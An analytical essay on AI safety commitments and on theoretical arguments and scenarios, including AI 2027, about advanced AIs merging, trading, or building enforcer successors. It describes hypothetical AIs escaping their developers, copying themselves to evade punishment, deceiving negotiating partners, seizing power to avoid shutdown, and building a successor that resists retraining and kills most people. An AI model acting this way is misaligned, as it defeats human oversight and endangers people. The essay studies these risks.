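On September 29, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Each company is to monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding." Microsoft's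 chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

The accord concerns how companies check their models, not how fast they develop them. Each company has a lot of room to decide what counts as a good check, because the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify one way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both comply while taking very different precautions. In early December, the signers agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first review by their board committees by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

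In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to common limits on their models until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A numerical limit would be easier to verify than a promise to be careful, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

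Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that malfunction. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. A developer that stays out of such an agreement can gain when its rivals hold back.

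On November 30, Anthropic unilaterally postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and its control over the model's behavior. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay the training further if its safeguards aren't ready by January.

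Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Securities law made Anthropic's description of its plans more credible, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep waiting. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

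Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raises a broader objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to race as well. In terms of the race model, Anthropic may persuade other teams to choose a higher level of safety, but it also adds a team to the race. The model doesn't show which effect is larger, because its teams don't imitate each other.

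In his second essay, Amodei calls for laws that would replace these promises with outside enforcement. Developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of any model that didn't meet safety standards suited to its abilities. The laws would make cooperation among developers depend less on each one's willingness to continue, roughly as the Constitution did for the states. They would apply only where American law does, so binding the companies' foreign rivals would still require a treaty. Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI development.

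## Arguments and scenarios about AI systems that trade or merge

The case for expecting advanced AIs to merge rests on the resources needed to enforce an agreement. Dai argued in his 2008 message that two AIs have to check a joint successor only once, whereas somebody has to watch the parties to a contract for as long as it runs. If watching took 1 unit of resources a year and checking a successor took 10, a contract would use fewer resources for a deal lasting nine years, and a merger would use fewer for any deal lasting more than ten.

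Distance makes a contract even harder to enforce. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines rival groups spread across the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light-years wide. A message from the edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the center, and the reply would take just as long. The congress could send inspectors, but cheaters could destroy them. Tomasik suggests that the groups could instead agree on one compromise before anyone sets out, and send the same design everywhere. A single check of the successor's goal is enough only if that goal never changes, and Tomasik warns that complex AIs may not keep the same goals for billions of years.

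### Values handshakes

In 2018, the writer Scott Alexander described how two AIs might merge instead of going to war. One AI's goal is to turn the universe into paperclips. The other, built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy, has the goal of making thumbtacks. If they fought, the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, and both AIs can work this out. So they agree to rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Such a merger has become known as a values handshake.

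Alexander thinks a handshake is better than a treaty that divides up space, because a merged AI can put each resource to its best use and has no internal rivalry for a third party to exploit. Suppose one region could yield 300 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks, and another 100 paperclips or 300 thumbtacks. A treaty that gave the paperclip AI 60% of each region and the thumbtack AI 40% would produce 240 paperclips and 160 thumbtacks. A merged AI would make 300 of each. Two AIs with a treaty could get the same result by swapping land, so merging mainly saves them the negotiation.

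The weights are harder to set than the story suggests. If every piece of matter can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, a merged AI that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 makes only paperclips, because each paperclip scores higher than a thumbtack. The thumbtack AI would have done better to fight, since war gave it a 40% chance of winning. With the square-root utilities from the earlier merger example, the same weights would divide the matter 69 to 31. So, as in that example, the AIs have to choose weights that give each of them at least as much as it expects from a war, rather than simply basing the weights on power.

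Tomasik uses each side's chance of winning as a guide to what it should receive, but doesn't specify how the sides would arrange this. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, and the two groups are racing to control the first powerful AI. Each group has an even chance of winning, and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average. The welfarists could instead agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at 60. Like Fearon, he concludes that well-informed rivals should prefer a settlement. He accepts that such settlements favor the strong and sees no way to avoid this.

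The parties also have to agree before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares this to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterward. Similarly, rival powers might both gain by agreeing to share resources while either could still win. Once the paperclip AI is certain to win, it has no reason to agree to make thumbtacks.

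### What merging would mean for people

Dai drew two further conclusions in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The first was a reply to Robin Hanson, who had compared a future with highly capable robots to a country one might retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought that people could live comfortably on their savings if the law that robots used to keep the peace among themselves also applied to people.

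Dai answered that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain the laws that protected people. In Dai's view, working to preserve those laws would probably be futile.

This depends on how completely the AIs merge. If a thousand AIs merged into ten blocs, the blocs would still need rules for dealing with each other, but those rules might not protect anyone else. In the nineteenth century, European powers agreed with each other on how to divide Africa, and their agreements did little for the people who lived there.

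Dai's second conclusion was that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets its developers shut it down or change it, seemed unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible. If the two built a joint successor that the developers of the corrigible AI could still change, the other AI would be handing its resources to something those developers could redirect. If the developers couldn't change the successor, they would lose the control they had built into their own AI. Developers who keep their AI corrigible may therefore leave it weaker than rivals that can merge.

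"Impossible" may be too strong, because B might accept the risk in exchange for a larger share. If B wanted half the benefit and thought there was a 10% chance that A's developers would redirect everything, a share of about 56% would compensate it. But the share B needs rises quickly with the risk, and at a 50% risk B would need the entire benefit.

### What the AIs would have to combine and check

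Critics of Dai's 2019 argument doubted that AIs would have utility functions to combine. An AI may behave as though it were maximizing something, but that goal could be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can write down. Averaging the goals of two AIs would then be no easier than averaging the goals of two people.

Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate over what a successor should value and build it together. He also thought that an AI able to separate its values from the rest of itself could merge more easily and outcompete those that couldn't. He expected AIs with simple goals to find this easiest, which he considered bad for people.

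The reply shows that merging doesn't require explicit utility functions, but this version is less simple than the original. The AIs would have to describe their compromise, and they would run the same risk of leaving gaps as states building a joint successor. Gatlen, a blogger who doubts that rival AIs would cooperate in this way, also thinks merging would take too long. He gives a 90% chance that a very advanced AI would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with 99% accuracy. He describes his probabilities as intuitions, so the figure mainly shows how doubtful he is.

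Critics also pointed out that software can escape punishment. A person who breaks a contract has a body that the police can find, but an AI might copy itself to another computer and carry on. This is a bigger problem for contracts than for mergers, because a merger doesn't rely on the threat of punishment. But an AI could also hide a copy of its old self during a merger, and its partner would then have given up everything to a successor that still had that copy as a rival.

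Checking the work of a more capable partner is even harder. In Gatlen's example, if two AIs fight, the stronger has a 40% chance of winning, the weaker has a 10% chance, and there is a 50% chance that they destroy each other. Suppose the stronger AI offers to build a successor that gives the weaker one a 20% share of everything. The weaker AI gets twice what it expects from fighting if the offer is honest and nothing if it isn't, so it should accept only if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be honest.

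It could demand a larger share to make up for the risk. But an honest partner expects 40% from a fight, so it would never give up more than 60%. A dishonest partner would promise anything, so a very generous offer is suspicious. Gatlen compares this to the lemon problem in used-car markets. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay full price for either, so owners of good cars have less reason to sell.

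An AI might not want to build a successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people do, because the new AI might have different goals and be impossible to control. The same argument applies to a joint successor that is more capable than its makers. An AI that otherwise expected to lose to a rival might still accept that risk.

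### A successor with two sets of values

Two detailed scenarios explore how AIs might make such deals. They are arguments told as stories, and a reader can judge whether each step follows from the last. But nobody has observed AIs doing any of this, and the stories' endings are not evidence that such deals would work.

The first scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a race between an American company and a Chinese one. (Alexander also described values handshakes.) In one of its two endings, the race continues. The leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival both have goals that their developers never intended, and each encourages its government to build new weapons. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace both AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will want America and China to flourish.

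The two AIs design Consensus-1 together and give it a compromise between their own goals that gives no weight to people's interests. Consensus-1 runs the economy well for a while, then kills almost everyone in 2030 because they are in its way.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how two sides that don't trust each other could complete such a handover. Each side gradually replaces its old AIs with the new one while monitoring the other side. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, and both have switched 30 of them to the new AI when one breaks the agreement. That country controls 70 units and faces 130, made up of the other country's 100 and the 30 of its own that now run the new AI. Once both have switched 70 units, a country that breaks the agreement has 30 against 170. Secret data centers don't help much, because the new AI would search for them.

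This works only if the new AI is loyal to the agreement. If the stronger AI had secretly made the new AI loyal to the stronger side, the replacement would help it cheat. After each side had replaced 30 units, the stronger AI would command 130 and the weaker 70. In the scenario, Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person by mid-2028, while its Chinese rival is only mildly superhuman earlier that year. The story doesn't explain in detail how the weaker AI checked the design. The governments lose because they fail to check it.

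### Three AIs and an enforcer

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the first scenario's starting point by giving the leading American company two close competitors. Three AIs end up negotiating. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Agent-4, which has escaped from the company that built it, and Deep-2, China's leading AI, have goals of their own.

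Agent-4 and Deep-2 first cooperate in an arrangement the story likens to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of the two working throughout the Chinese company. Their objectives remain separate, and each would betray the other if it could seize power alone. Neither can, so they keep cooperating.

Deep-2 and Agent-4 then gain control of weapons around the world, but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer it a deal. The three agree to divide outer space, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, and 25% to Elara-3 to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also gets to do as it likes with Earth.

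A split based on the chance of winning would have given Agent-4 and Deep-2 much less than 75%. They do better because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and would rather have a certain share than risk losing everything. Suppose Elara-3 values all of space at 100 and a quarter of it at 95. Even without counting those deaths, it would prefer the quarter to a 90% chance of the whole. An AI that cares about people can therefore be in a weaker bargaining position than one that doesn't.

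The AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else takes almost a year. In the meantime, governments that have signed a public arms-control treaty shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They have to keep undeclared computing power below 5% and watch for biological weapons. In this scenario, the single check that makes merging attractive would come after a long and expensive period of ordinary enforcement.

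#### Merger or enforcer?

The two versions of Consensus-1 do different jobs. The first is a joint successor, so nobody is left with a separate claim to enforce. The second enforces an agreement among three AIs that still exist and still want different things. Its author compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbors can't steal from them.

The difference would matter when something unexpected turned up. Suppose explorers find a planet in Agent-4's territory that is worth 1 to Agent-4 and 20 to Elara-3. A joint successor with equal weights would use it for Elara-3's purposes immediately. The enforcer would leave it with Agent-4 until the two agreed on a price, which they might fail to do. But the enforcer doesn't need a formula that combines three sets of values. That avoids much of Gatlen's objection, although the enforcer's makers still have to build an AI that reliably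 follows a treaty.

Like a merger, the enforcer is hard to undo. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a similar enforcer that puts the treaty above any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This supports Dai's point about corrigible AIs. An AI that answers to people can make a deal, as Elara-3 does with the White House's approval, but the enforcer it helps to build must not answer to them. If the makers misdescribe the treaty, they can't easily correct the mistake. In the later story, the AIs are only fairly sure that they have built Consensus-1 correctly.

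The resemblance between the two scenarios isn't independent support for the idea, because the later one took Consensus-1 from the first. The later scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty serving many nations, and found problems with both. He says he doesn't know whether this reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. He also chose the ending in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to work out than a world war.

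### A lottery instead of a merger

Gatlen suggests that rival AIs might draw lots instead of merging their values, with the winner taking control and the loser being deleted. In his example, the stronger AI wins the lottery 80% of the time and the weaker AI wins 20% of the time. Each has twice the chance of winning that it would have in a fight, and the ratio between their chances stays the same.

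Both would accept other odds too, because any lottery that gives the stronger AI a 40% to 90% chance is better for both than fighting. So they still have to bargain over the odds. If they split the benefit of avoiding destruction equally, each would gain 25 percentage points, and the odds would be 65 to 35.

A lottery would especially suit an AI that values having everything more than twice as much as having half. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the greatest possible value, while a coin toss for all of it would give half on average. The agent would therefore refuse to divide space with an equally strong rival, but it might agree to a coin toss.

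Two AIs could run the draw fairly by combining secretly chosen numbers, as Kalai and colleagues describe. Getting the loser to accept the result is harder, because accepting leaves it with no chance of control, while fighting gives it the same chance it had before the draw. The table shows what happens if one or both AIs refuse to accept a loss.

| What the AIs do | Stronger AI takes control | Weaker AI takes control | Neither survives |
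|---|---|---|---|
| Fight without a lottery | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Both accept the result | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Stronger AI fights if it loses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Weaker AI fights if it loses | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Either fights if it loses | 40% | 10% | 50% |

If only one AI keeps the agreement, it does worse than if it had fought from the start. The weaker AI's chance of control falls from 10% to 2% if only it keeps the agreement, and the stronger AI's chance falls from 40% to 32% if only the stronger one does. Each therefore needs to know that the other will be bound.

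Gatlen recognizes this problem. The lottery requires a device that can delete the loser and all its copies, but an AI that controlled the device could use it before the draw, and no more powerful third party exists to hold it. The two AIs could build an enforcer like Consensus-1 to conduct the lottery, but they would then have to design and check a new AI together, which is much of the work the lottery was supposed to avoid. Simulating the war and accepting the simulated result has the same weakness.

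### Contract rights for AIs

Most deals in these scenarios are between AIs, but in 2024 Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that the law should let AIs make contracts with people. AIs would also need rights to own property and to sue, since a contract would be of little use without them. The proposal partly resembles Hanson's view that people should rely on law more than on robots sharing their values.

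Salib and Goldstein think people and AIs with different goals could face a prisoner's dilemma. People might want to shut the AIs down before the AIs can harm them, and the AIs might want to take power before people can shut them down. Like Fearon's gunslingers, neither side could believe the other's promise of peace. Contracts would help by creating many small exchanges that benefit both sides, so each would have something to lose by attacking.

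Suppose an AI gains 1 a year by trading with people and values each year's gain at 90% of the previous year's. Trading forever is worth 10 to it. If it could seize something worth 8 by attacking, but doing so would end trade, it does better to keep trading. People need to know roughly what the AI gains from trade, but not what it ultimately wants. That is a large advantage over relying on shared values, which are difficult to instill and to check.

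But the peace lasts only while trade is worth more to the AI than attacking. If the AI learns to do most of what people do for it, and trade becomes worth only 0.5 a year, trading forever is worth 5 while attacking still gains 8. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize. People often cite this as a reason to expect peace, but it doesn't show that trade is worth more than theft. People would still own land, power plants and other things an AI could use, and the AI may have more reason to take them as human labor becomes less valuable. An AI that really shared people's values would treat them well even when it no longer needed them.

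*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises another objection. People sometimes keep a promise out of honor, even after the other side has done its part and can offer nothing more. An AI could get all the practical benefits of a good reputation without having a sense of honor, so it might keep its promises only while doing so was useful. Contract rights are designed for parties like that, but such motives limit what the rights can achieve. An AI might reliably deliver software for payment each week, but it has much less reason to honor an agreement in which people give it power now in return for a share of its wealth in fifty years.

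It is also unclear whom to sue. If a thousand copies of an AI are running and one breaks a contract, punishing that copy may not matter to the others. One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", a company that people own and AIs run. The company would hold the property and sign the contracts, so a copy that fled would leave the assets behind. The AIs running the company would also have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, which would make the company's behavior more consistent. But the threat of losing the assets deters only AIs that need them and expect courts to protect them. If the most powerful AIs had already merged, as Dai expects, they would have little use for courts, and no court would be strong enough to enforce people's contracts with them.
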